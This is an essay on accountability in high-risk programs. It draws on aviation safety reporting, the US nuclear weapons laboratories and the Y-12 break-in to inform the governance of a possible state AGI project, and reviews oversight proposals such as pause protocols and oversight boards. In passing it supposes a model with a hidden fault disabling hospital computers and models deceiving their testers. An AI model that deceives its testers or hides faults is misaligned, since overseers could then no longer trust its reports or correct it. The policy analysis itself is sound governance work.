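American pilots have had a similar bargain since the 1970s. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on approach to an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. Flying's *ASRS*, a magazine guide to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, traces the system's creation in 1975 to the TWA crash and the lack of any industry-wide way to share such information.

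The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licenses, so a pilot who has broken a rule by mistake has a reason not to tell the FAA. The space agency NASA can't punish pilots, so the FAA asked it to run the safety reporting system. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that this was meant to keep people who file reports anonymous and so encourage more of them to come forward.

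Anyone can send a report, including controllers, mechanics and flight attendants. The form has an identification strip with the sender's contact details, which NASA's staff can use if they have questions. They stamp the strip with the time and return it to the sender without keeping a copy, and they delete anything else that could identify the people involved. They remove the names before passing urgent warnings to the FAA, and they publish periodic findings for everyone else. However, NASA refers reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

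The FAA promises not to use the other reports to punish anyone. It can still learn about a violation in another way, perhaps from a controller who watched it happen on radar, and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her license if all of the following are true:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The incident involved no crime or accident and did not reveal that she was unqualified or incompetent.
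- The FAA has not found her in violation in an earlier enforcement case within the past five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip is proof that the person named on it filed a report. Only that person gets the immunity, so a captain can't send one report for the whole crew. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that NASA also prefers separate reports because they give it a fuller picture of what happened.

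The protection is narrow. A pilot who makes an honest mistake can describe it without giving the FAA evidence against her, and she avoids a penalty if the FAA catches her anyway. Someone who deliberately flies too low gets nothing from filing a report. A careless pilot can't keep relying on the immunity, because each finding of a violation rules it out for five years. Pilots get no immunity after an accident, when the public is most likely to want someone to answer for it.

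The system does fairly well on the four questions. It produces more information about failures, from people who saw what happened. The FAA has the authority to change a confusing procedure, though the hazard remains until the agency or someone else acts. The FAA may also have a stronger reason to act, because if pilots had reported a problem for years before a crash, it couldn't credibly claim that nobody had known.

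Outside checks are weaker. An advisory committee from across aviation helps oversee the system, and anyone can read the published findings. But outsiders can't easily verify a particular report, because NASA has deleted details that could identify the person who filed it.

NASA (2021) has discussed applying the model in other fields. The immunity would be easy to copy, but a new system would also need a recipient that people trusted not to punish them, staff who understood the reports, and somebody with the power to fix the problems they found. Without those, it would protect people who made mistakes but might not prevent further mistakes.

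According to the pilot-training site Boldmethod, NASA has received more than 1.5 million reports since the system began operating on April 15, 1976. The FAA said in 2021 that there had never been a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. This is good evidence that people use the system and that their reports stay confidential, but it doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, navigation equipment and training have improved too. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports could mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they have become more willing to admit them. Pilots also have the strongest reason to file when they think somebody saw their mistake.

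## A precedent: the US nuclear weapons laboratories

Pilots can describe their mistakes freely partly because little about flying a passenger jet is secret. A state AGI program would probably keep much of its work secret, and the US nuclear weapons program is a closer precedent for that. The government's contractor-operated laboratories have done secret, dangerous and technically difficult work since 1943, when the University of California began running the first of them, Los Alamos, for the Army's Manhattan Project. Some of these laboratories now take part in the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research.

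The laboratories are an imperfect precedent because private companies already employ most of the leading AI researchers and own most of the computers. In 1943 no company made atomic bombs, so the government had to build the factories and gather the scientists itself. The government would also have less leverage over an AI company than over a contractor running Los Alamos, which couldn't go on designing bombs for other customers if it lost the laboratory. An AI company that lost a government contract could keep its staff, its chips and most of its business.

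AI models are also easier to steal. Someone who copied a model would need only enough computing power to run it, while someone who copied a bomb design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, scarce materials that guards can lock up and weigh. The original model would still be in place, so the program might never notice the theft.

### Who answers to whom

The Secretary of Energy, who sits in the president's cabinet, answers to Congress for the weapons laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, runs the weapons program. Its field offices monitor and assess the contractors that operate the laboratories. The contractors hire the scientists, maintain the buildings and handle the plutonium.

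Each contractor works under a management and operating contract. According to *Nuclear Safety* (2020), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, such a contract covers operating, maintaining or supporting a government site on the government's behalf. If NNSA replaces a contractor, the government keeps the laboratory, and most of the staff usually stay on under the new one.

The government also pays the damages when these companies are held liable for nuclear accidents. Suppose an explosion at a weapons plant spread plutonium over a nearby town, and the residents won $3 billion in damages. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government would pay, even if the contractor's managers had been careless. The limit on what it would pay is more than $10 billion per accident.

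Without this indemnity, few companies would accept the work, and a company that did might go bankrupt before it paid its victims. But the indemnity also removes a financial incentive to be careful. In 1988 Congress partly restored that incentive by letting the department fine contractors that broke nuclear safety rules. For years, though, the universities and other nonprofits that ran several laboratories didn't have to pay these fines.

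Price-Anderson transfers the cost of an accident from the company to the government, but the residents could still blame the company, and NNSA could still refuse to renew its contract. A government that wanted AI companies to do dangerous work might have to offer them similar protection, and it would then need another way to deter carelessness.

### The Rudman report and a new agency

In March 1999, amid allegations that China had obtained weapon designs from the US nuclear weapons laboratories, President Clinton asked a board of outside advisers to investigate security at the laboratories. Warren Rudman, a former senator, led a four-member panel that interviewed more than 100 witnesses in about three months. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) praised the laboratories' science but called their record on secrecy the worst the panel's members had ever encountered.

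When the panel asked senior officials to whom they were accountable, they always answered, "It depends." The department had about 11,000 federal employees and more than 100,000 contract employees. A worker might answer to headquarters, a field office in another state, a company or a laboratory director on another floor. Until that year, nine security organizations in the department had overseen a single laboratory, Sandia.

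Leadership turnover made reform harder and mostly protected the officials who stayed. The Department of Energy had nine secretaries in 22 years, so career officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave. A task force proposed security reforms in 1990, but they were almost entirely abandoned after the next administration took office. A deputy secretary drew up another list of reforms in 1996, and the department dropped it when he left.

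The department did spend heavily on some kinds of protection. In 1996 its inspector general found that the Oak Ridge sites had more than three weapons for every armed guard, and Los Alamos more than four. Around the same time, auditors found that the laboratories did too little to screen more than 1,500 visitors a year from countries the department considered sensitive. The panel observed that foreign agents probably couldn't get in by force, but they could apply for a pass and talk to people inside.

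The department may have bought so many guns and fences partly because they are easy to show to a congressional committee. It was also responding to a 1983 report warning that terrorists could attack the laboratories, and it was slow to adjust when espionage became the greater worry.

Penalties were another weakness. A 1998 review found that the government had no adequate way to punish a contractor for poor day-to-day security short of ending its contract. The government would not replace the company running a nuclear laboratory because an employee had mislaid a document, so the threat was of little use against small failures.

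The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board panel couldn't establish what spies had taken. It also criticized politicians for presenting possible damage as probable disaster and ordinary delay as conspiracy. But it explicitly rejected the idea that if everyone was responsible, no one was.

Rudman's panel proposed either a semi-autonomous agency inside the department or a fully independent one like NASA. Congress chose the first option later that year, and NNSA began work in 2000. The secretary could give the new agency orders, but other department officials could not. On paper, this shortened the chain of command. But the panel had warned that new lines of accountability would almost certainly not be enough unless people in the laboratories also began to take security seriously.

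### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium, and in 2012 it planned to spend about $150 million on security. Before dawn on July 28 that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that held the uranium. They spray-painted the walls, splashed them with blood and hit them with a hammer.

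The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the guards responded to the break-in by activists. The alarms worked, but one officer looked for the cause with a movable camera, which the rules didn't allow for this purpose, and didn't notice the intruders in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive told investigators that he hadn't seen the intruders until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

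A fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant," so repairs could wait, while Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, rated its cameras "critical." Y-12's periodic tests checked only whether a device was sending a signal, not whether all of its features worked. If one broken feature had been working, it would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.

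NNSA had divided the work between two companies. B&W Y-12 managed the plant, including its cameras and alarms, while WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate federal contract. After the break-in, each party offered an explanation.

| Party | What it controlled | What its officials could say |
|---|---|---|
| B&W Y-12 | Cameras, alarms and repairs | Money and maintenance staff were short |
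| WSI Oak Ridge | Guards and their training | They had raised many concerns about the new security equipment |
| Federal officials at the site | Day-to-day oversight | Under NNSA's governance system, they "could no longer intervene" |
| NNSA headquarters | Budget and policy | Reports from the site had been good |

Most of these explanations were at least partly true. The guard company had recommended delaying some of the new equipment, but B&W's project manager treated many of its concerns as improvements to make later. After NNSA told the plant to plan for a smaller security budget, the guard company stopped its nightly interior patrols. Two federal officials described the limits on their role. One said he was instructed to check whether the contractors accomplished the mission, not how they did it.

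Headquarters rated the contractors highly because of quarterly reports from the federal site office, but the site office had based those reports on the contractors' assessments of themselves. Everyone appeared to agree, but only the contractors had done the assessing, much as the rocket engineers had relied on one colleague's inspection. An AGI program would make the same mistake if headquarters approved a model on the strength of the laboratory's own tests. Federal and contractor officials also received a daily list of broken equipment, but neither group worked out how the combined faults affected the plant's security.

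The consequences fell mostly on the contractors. Officials removed B&W's chief operating officer at the plant and sent an extra senior federal official to oversee security, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Federal official says Y-12 security breach demands swift strong action* (2012). At least three managers of the guard force lost their posts, and the company fired one guard for failing to take control of the intruders, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Break-In Reveals "Ineptitude" at Nuke Facility, Probe Finds*. The guard disputed the accusation.

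NNSA asked B&W to explain why it should keep its contract, but also put B&W in charge of the guards, so that one contractor was responsible for both the cameras and the people watching them. B&W then ended WSI's contract. In January 2013 NNSA chose a different group of companies to run Y-12, although it had started the competition before the break-in.

The response also made the plant safer, at least for a while. Within a day, Y-12 had reclassified the cameras as critical. It repaired the broken ones and added barriers, but one of the repaired cameras failed again within days.

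A few weeks after the break-in, investigators discovered that guards had seen the questions for a security test in advance. Somebody had emailed the test to the guard company for comment, without detailed instructions to keep it secret. The DOE Office of Inspector General again found problems with how NNSA supervised its contractors, an approach known as "eyes on, hands off," according to Security Magazine. Inspectors had already found a similar problem at Oak Ridge in 2005, when guards signed attendance sheets for training they hadn't received.

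### Too little control, or too much

In early 2013, Congress ordered a review of how the government managed the nuclear weapons program. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led the panel. In its 2014 report, the panel described the program's governance as inefficient and ineffective, and judged that this put the whole program at risk in the long term. It made 19 recommendations, according to a National Academies summary.

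Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014) quotes Augustine as saying that people responsible for the work "often find their decisions ignored or overturned." He also described mistrust between NNSA officials and the laboratories. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (2015) reviewed the panel's work and listed among the concerns that NNSA's direction encouraged risk avoidance and excessive control while paying too little attention to results.

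NNSA could supervise too much and too little at once, so this is compatible with the findings at Y-12, where federal officials had complained that they weren't allowed to control enough. Suppose a field office requires a laboratory to get approval for every business trip and file a monthly report on its safety training. The office will produce a great deal of paper, and its staff can show that they did their jobs without anyone having to ask why a camera has been broken since January. Meanwhile, the laboratory's staff will spend more time on these checks than the office's.

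The panel also thought that NNSA's semi-independence had made accountability worse. The department and the agency each had staff who could claim a say over the laboratories. Mies (2016) told a congressional committee that Congress should replace the agency with an Office of Nuclear Security inside the department. The secretary would set policy, and the office's director would have unquestioned authority to carry it out.

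Two expert panels, fifteen years apart, saw confused accountability and recommended moving the weapons program in opposite directions. Rudman's panel wanted to protect it from the department's bureaucracy, and the later panel wanted to bring it back into the department. Both may have been right about the confusion, but neither could test its remedy, because the country has only one such program and can't run it under two structures at once.

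Congress kept NNSA. A later National Academies panel reported that the agency had taken a number of steps to address these concerns.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress had tried a different approach in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five members to the Board. It oversees more than 150 facilities at ten sites, but it doesn't run them, write safety rules or fine anyone. In 2020 it had resident inspectors at five of the sites, who watched the work and sent in weekly reports.

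If the Board sees a serious danger, it can send the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation. The secretary must accept or reject it in writing, publish the answer and the reasons for it, and report both to Congress. A secretary who accepts must also prepare a plan to carry out the recommendation. The Board can also require the department to report on a safety problem.

This procedure uses the secretary's fear of blame. He can reject a recommendation, but if the accident it warned of then happens, anyone can read the warning and his reasons for rejecting it. He also remains fully responsible for the facility, because the Board has no authority over it and can't share the blame for how it is run. A critic could object that the Board has little reason to care what its advice costs, though the law requires it to consider whether a recommendation is technically and economically feasible.

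There is some evidence that the Board has changed what the department does. By 2020 the Board had made at least seven recommendations on workers' health and safety, and the department had accepted all of them. In 2017 the directors of the national laboratories complained that the department had let the Board become the "de facto regulator" of all its operations, including ones unrelated to nuclear weapons. Their complaint suggests that the Board's advice was having an effect.

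But the department sometimes answers the Board without doing much to prevent an accident. In 2024 the Board warned that nobody had checked whether geological faults in an underground laboratory in Nevada were active. Scientists there combine nuclear material with high explosives, and an earthquake could knock something onto an experiment and set it off. The department replied that NNSA was planning to investigate. More than a year later, the Board said no substantive action had followed, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026).

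The department has also tried to limit what the Board can see. In May 2018 it issued an order that let its officials decide what information the Board needed, a decision the law had left to the Board. The order allowed them to withhold drafts and exempted less hazardous facilities. It also defined the public as people outside a site's boundaries, so the Board would no longer protect the workers inside. That month, NNSA told the Board's staff that they could no longer attend certain safety discussions at Pantex, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. The staff had observed such meetings since the 1990s.

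The department argued that the old rules had blurred the difference between the owner of the facilities and an outside adviser, and that the new order didn't hinder the Board. The first argument may have some merit, since engineers might speak less frankly about an unfinished analysis when an outsider is taking notes. But GAO found that several of the order's restrictions were inconsistent with the law. Congress amended the law in December 2019 to confirm the Board's authority, and the department replaced the order six months later. In February 2022 the two sides signed an agreement on access, as GAO had recommended. The Board regained its access after a dispute of almost four years.

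### The four questions

Here is how each arrangement does on the four questions about protective measures.

| Arrangement | Does it change the hazard? | Does responsibility go with control? | Does information about failures increase? | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson indemnity | Only through the fines | No, the government pays for accidents the contractor could prevent | Not by itself | Mostly after an accident, in court |
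| A semi-autonomous NNSA | Unclear | In part, with continued overlap | Not by itself | Yes, through Congress and its auditors |
| Separate contracts at Y-12 | Probably made it worse | No | No, mostly good news reached headquarters | Yes, but the full inquiry came after the break-in |
| Heavy compliance oversight | Only where the rules fit the danger | No, officials could overturn decisions without doing the work | More paperwork, not necessarily more knowledge | Yes, for compliance, but less easily for safety |
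| Safety Board | Yes, when the department acts | Yes, the secretary keeps both | Yes | Yes, through published recommendations and answers |

The Safety Board does best, although it has the least power over the laboratories. The NNSA row is the hardest to fill in because the Y-12 break-in was a serious failure under the NNSA, but Rudman's panel had found serious failures before the agency existed. The panel had also mainly studied espionage and lost secrets rather than physical security.

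Secrecy doesn't rule out this kind of outside check. Much of the Board's work concerns classified facilities, and its staff can hold security clearances. It can tell the public that a ceiling might fall on an experiment without explaining how the experiment works. Disclosing safety problems without revealing secrets might be harder in an AGI program if attackers could use the description of a model's fault to exploit it.

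### Fewer people watching

Even a well-designed safety board can lose its quorum, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board did in February 2025, when a retirement left it with two members, one fewer than it needed. The acting chairman's term ended in October, which left a single member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Before leaving, he gave senior staff the power to set reporting requirements, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) announced.

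GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) warned that the Board's authority would be limited with only one member. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Board would lose the power to make formal recommendations by January 2026 unless it got new members. Without formal recommendations to answer in public, the energy secretary can quietly ignore the Board's advice. A president could therefore weaken the Board by leaving its seats empty, without issuing an order that Congress might overturn.

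Federal supervision has also become thinner. During the government shutdown in fiscal year 2026, some NNSA contractors continued significant work with few federal employees there to observe them, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (2026). The Board had made a recommendation about these on-site federal observers in 1992. The Board's own resident inspectors counted as essential staff and could keep working.

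The shutdown was temporary, but NNSA has also lost permanent staff. Its federal workforce fell from 1,991 in late 2024 to 1,755 in early 2026, while its workload reached the highest level since the Cold War, according to Defense Daily's *GAO* (2026), a news article on an October audit. A smaller staff could still supervise well if it gave up the paperwork that Augustine and Mies criticized and spent more time watching the work, but the figures don't show whether NNSA has done that.

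The department has shifted some tasks from federal employees to contractors at Hanford, a former plutonium plant that it is cleaning up. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* (Cary, 2026) reports that some federal project directors there need up to ten years to qualify fully. An AGI program would also find it hard to replace experienced supervisors, because many of the people who understood the models well enough to question a contractor would already work for one.

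## Who would be responsible inside a state AGI program

A supervisor who doesn't understand a contractor's model can still sign the form that approves it. If the model causes an accident, people can hold her responsible for a decision she had no real way to judge. An engineer at the company may have been able to prevent the accident, but few people outside the company would know the engineer's name.

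Suppose that a state AGI program releases a model with a hidden fault, and the model shuts down the computers in several hospitals. The worst arrangement is one where the people who had enough control to prevent the accident can also credibly say that the decision was not theirs, because they then have little to fear from it. Who these people would be probably depends on the form of the program.

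| Form of program | Who could best prevent the failure | Who could credibly say, "That was not my decision" |
|---|---|---|
| Government-run project | The director and her engineers | The president, if he left technical decisions to her |
| Private laboratory under contract | The company, for faults in the model, and officials, for the budget and schedule | Each side, about the other side's part |
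| Private firm under government direction | The company, and any official who could stop it | Officials, if the company hid the fault, or executives, if officials ordered the release |

### A single government-run project

The director of a government-run project would have the fewest excuses. Her own employees would have trained the model, and she could have ordered more tests. The president could say he had left those decisions to her, unless he had publicly promised a release date.

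A short chain of command is of limited use if outsiders can't see it. In a secret project, the public might learn that a government model had failed without learning who approved it or what warnings that person had received. The chain might also be less simple than it sounds. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed project has a board, an audit team, a risk monitoring team and several safety teams, and most of them would have had some part in deciding to release the model.

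### Contractors and the Boyle defense

If the state uses a contractor, the company's engineers know the model and can look for faults, but officials decide how much time and money they have. After the hospital accident, the company could say that officials had refused it an extra month for tests, and officials could reply that the company never told them the month was necessary. Both statements could be true, as were most of the explanations given after the Y-12 break-in.

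American law might also protect the company. *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) concerned David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot who survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned inside the aircraft. His father sued the manufacturer, partly because the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000. The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that state law can't make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

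1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to check its ruling against this test. The majority reasoned that a military design often trades safety against performance, and that the law already protects the government from lawsuits over such choices. It argued that if juries could make contractors pay damages for these choices, contractors would raise their prices and the government would end up paying anyway.

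The duty to warn exists because a manufacturer might otherwise gain by keeping quiet, since a warning could lose it the contract. But the duty covers only dangers the manufacturer knows about, so one that would rather not know still has a reason to test less.

It is unclear how much the defense would help an AI company. Officials could specify the training data, the computing power and the required tests, but nobody specifies everything a large model will do. The hospitals' lawyers could argue that the government had never approved the fault because nobody had designed it. The company would have a better case if officials had knowingly accepted the weakness. It would have a worse one if it had sold the government its ordinary commercial model, since the Court's example of a weak defense is a stock helicopter that the government orders by model number. Appeals courts have also disagreed about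 whether the defense applies outside military contracts.

If the company's defense succeeded, the patients might get nothing unless Congress chose to compensate them. Federal law lets people sue the government when its employees are negligent, but it exempts policy judgments, and approving a model could count as one. The indemnity for nuclear contractors, by contrast, does pay the victims.

### When a partner runs the test

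In August 2026 Meta attributed a breach during AI testing to a misconfiguration by its partner Irregular, an AI security company. If Meta had run the test alone, any account of the breach would have been about its own work rather than a partner's.

Meta's explanation may be entirely accurate. A misconfiguration can explain how a test went wrong, but it doesn't show how carefully Meta chose its partner or checked the partner's work, and only Meta could make those decisions.

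A state AGI program could have a longer chain of contractors. The government might hire a laboratory, which hires a testing company, which rents computers from someone else. If a test went wrong, each could truthfully name the next one down, and the final account might blame a small firm that had no influence over the schedule. Even if that firm corrected its settings within a day, the program would still have the same model and the same habit of not checking.

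A specialist tester can also make a program safer, since it may know much more about testing than its client. But it needs the power to refuse a test that isn't ready, and the client needs to know enough to notice a bad setup. An investigator could ask who at each link of the chain could have caught the mistake, not just who made it.

### Private firms under government direction

An official who approves training runs can stop a dangerous model but can't repair it, because the people who understand it still work for the company. After the hospital accident, she could say that the company hadn't shown her the fault.

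An official's excuse would depend on what she had been able to see. If she had her own engineers and full access to the model, she couldn't easily plead ignorance. If the law entitled her only to a two-page summary, she would have a good excuse but little control. More access would therefore make the public safer but expose her to more blame, so she might be content with the summary if she wanted to protect herself.

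If officials ordered a release instead of permitting it, company executives who had advised against it in writing could show that the decision wasn't theirs. Their advice would also have given officials a last chance to reconsider.

### What existed in Washington in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the US government had no known AGI program, but it had begun several AI initiatives that divide responsibility in different ways.

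President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national initiative to build a scientific platform. It is meant to speed up research with AI, powerful computers and quantum technology. Commentators have compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it is not a state AGI laboratory. Its director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade.

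About 15 federal agencies have joined the Genesis Mission and committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, and a consortium has around 70 members. The first year produced 297 projects. National laboratories, universities and companies apply for money as teams. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the teams typically own what they invent while the government gets the right to use it.

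Having a single director concentrates responsibility, but dividing the work among this many partners weakens that effect. If a company's model ruined an experiment at a national laboratory, the company could say it had only provided access, the laboratory could say it had followed the project plan, and the department could say it had only provided the money. The arrangement makes sense because the laboratories have the instruments and the companies have the models. But a department that relies on free computing from its partners may find it harder to discipline them.

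Congress also shares responsibility. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and Gil told FedScoop that funding limits what the mission can achieve. If the mission disappointed people, he could blame Congress. He has already faced the opposite complaint, and disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

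On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI.) The Force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The vice president and the treasury secretary are also members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

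The Force's direct line to the president concentrates responsibility at the top, because the president can't easily say that nobody told him about a danger. The mixed leadership spreads responsibility, because each leader has another full-time job and could blame a failure on a colleague's agency.

The Force's job is to coordinate and advise, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it won't be an AI research laboratory. Clayton could therefore become the best-known official after an AI accident even though, as head of the Force, he had no power to stop the model. He would also have to answer for it if America lost its lead in AI, since keeping that lead is the Force's stated task.

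The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027, and it had not appeared by late November. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Force will also examine how companies and agencies report AI breaches, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. If the Force finds those powers too weak, its report could give Congress a reason to expand Clayton's control to match his visibility.

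The Justice Department announced a separate task force on November 5. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and serves as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors should, on request, notify the task force when they seek to open an AI case and before they seek charges. This could make the law more consistent across districts. It also gives a few officials more influence over which companies are taken to court, and the same officials are supposed to advise on how to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation."

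Five days before Trump announced the Force, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. Hindustan Times reports that they agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

The Accord rightly places responsibility on the companies, which have most of the control. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces mainly embarrassment. The audit standard also depends on the designers' intentions, and a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still be dangerous. Requiring auditors to publish their findings could make faults much harder to ignore. If only the company saw the findings, it could say it had passed an audit, and the public would have to trust its account of what the auditor had checked.

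A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead create a cabinet department for AI. A cabinet secretary needs the Senate's approval and regularly testifies to Congress, so legislators would have one person to question after an accident. The secretary's ability to prevent an accident would depend on the department's powers and staff, and on whether it had to promote AI as well as restrain it. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission both jobs for nuclear power, then split the agency up in 1974 largely because the jobs conflicted.

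### Inside a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed account of what a government-run project would need. She says there are four priorities but lists only three, then describes seven safety features. Most of these features would reduce risk if people used them well, but several would also change who was held responsible for a failure.

| Proposal | Would it cut risk? | Would it move responsibility? |
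|---|---|---|
| Priority: assess how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make AI behave as intended | Yes, if leaders act on the answer | No, but leaders could no longer say that nobody had looked |
| Priority: keep the option of stopping | Yes, if leaders use it | No |
| Priority: plan for the period after AGI | Perhaps, mainly the risk of war or a seizure of power | No |
| Feature 1: information escalation | Yes | Yes, up to leaders who receive warnings |
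| Feature 2: pause protocols | Yes | Yes, partly down to staff who could stop the work |
| Feature 3: board oversight | Yes, if members can judge the evidence | Yes, from the director to the board |
| Feature 4: audit and risk monitoring | Yes, if leaders respond | Partly, to auditors and forecasters |
| Feature 5: geopolitics division | Yes, if it corrects false alarms about rivals | Partly, to intelligence analysts |
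| Feature 6: verification project | Perhaps later, through international agreements | Hardly |
| Feature 7: automated research plan | Yes, if people can keep up with the AI | It keeps responsibility with people |

Information escalation means getting bad news to the top quickly. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying a government system that, in its first year, cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could bring a formal case through a representative who kept their names secret, and leaders would have to resolve the dispute rather than just file the complaint. These measures would help leaders make safer decisions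 and take away the excuse that nobody had warned them.

The pause protocols would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately. Managers would need to approve longer pauses, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power through a cable that stops the production line.

This puts control where the first signs of trouble are likely to appear, but it also lets the director say after an accident that anyone could have stopped the run and nobody did. Silence could then pass for agreement, as on the call before the *Challenger* launch. The cable will only work if an engineer can't lose her job for raising a false alarm in good faith. Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that someone could use the power to sabotage the project. Her alternative is to let staff request a pause and have another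 team quickly review the request, which would be slower in a real emergency.

The board would do the most to change who is responsible. Congress would give it legal authority to forbid the training or internal use of a large model, whereas the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only advise. At each checkpoint, engineers would present a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

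After the hospital accident, the director could say that the board had approved the model. That would be a fair answer if she had shown its members everything she knew, but not if she had left out a worrying test. The law could reduce this problem by keeping her responsible for the evidence and making the board responsible for its judgment. It should also cover vacancies that leave the board without a quorum. The Safety Board lost its quorum in 2025, and if that happened to a board with binding powers, the project would have to stop or go ahead unchecked. A rule that it must stop would give the president a reason to fill the seats.

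Two further teams would watch the project from inside. An audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would look for weaknesses in the safety work. A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the members of the risk monitoring team to have no other job, because people who also decide whether to proceed may bias their estimates.

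She admits that nobody has an established method for making such estimates, which makes them useful to anyone trying to avoid blame. If the team put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5 percent and one happened, the director could cite the estimate, and the forecasters could say that unlikely things sometimes happen. Nobody could prove either of them wrong from a single case. The team's smaller predictions, such as how often the next model would deceive its testers, would be easier to check and would show whether anyone should trust its estimates of catastrophe.

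The geopolitics division would track rivals' progress and plan for crises such as the theft of a model. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping it separate from the people building AGI, who would have a reason to exaggerate how close a rival was. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. A separate division would also leave a record that investigators could use to check a director's claim that she had to hurry. The verification project would develop ways to check that other countries were keeping to an agreement to limit AI. It would do little to change who was held responsible for an accident, but without it a director who wanted to stop might have no way to know whether rivals had stopped too.

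The plan for automated research would limit how much authority the project gave to AI systems that do AI research. If three people can review a week of the project's work and AI makes the work 30 times as fast, the project would need 90 reviewers to keep the same scrutiny. If it kept only three, they would still sign the forms and be responsible for work they mostly hadn't seen. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up.

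Adopting all seven features would probably delay AGI, because engineers don't yet know how to write a convincing safety case for systems much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should accept the delay.

### The case for keeping development private

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) argues for leaving AGI development to companies. One or more companies would build AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide. The host government would set the safety rules, could block a product or halt development, and would promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom considers the present situation a rough version of this model.

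Part of Bostrom's case is about accountability. He expects the company and the government to have a kind of "dual veto," because either could refuse to go ahead. He also thinks a company would be more transparent than a project run by the security services. During the Manhattan Project, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. A listed company has to publish accounts, and its investors can sue it. Bostrom mentions disclosure rules, whistleblower provisions and lawsuits as reasons AI companies may prefer to stay private, but they are also ways to make a company answer for its mistakes.

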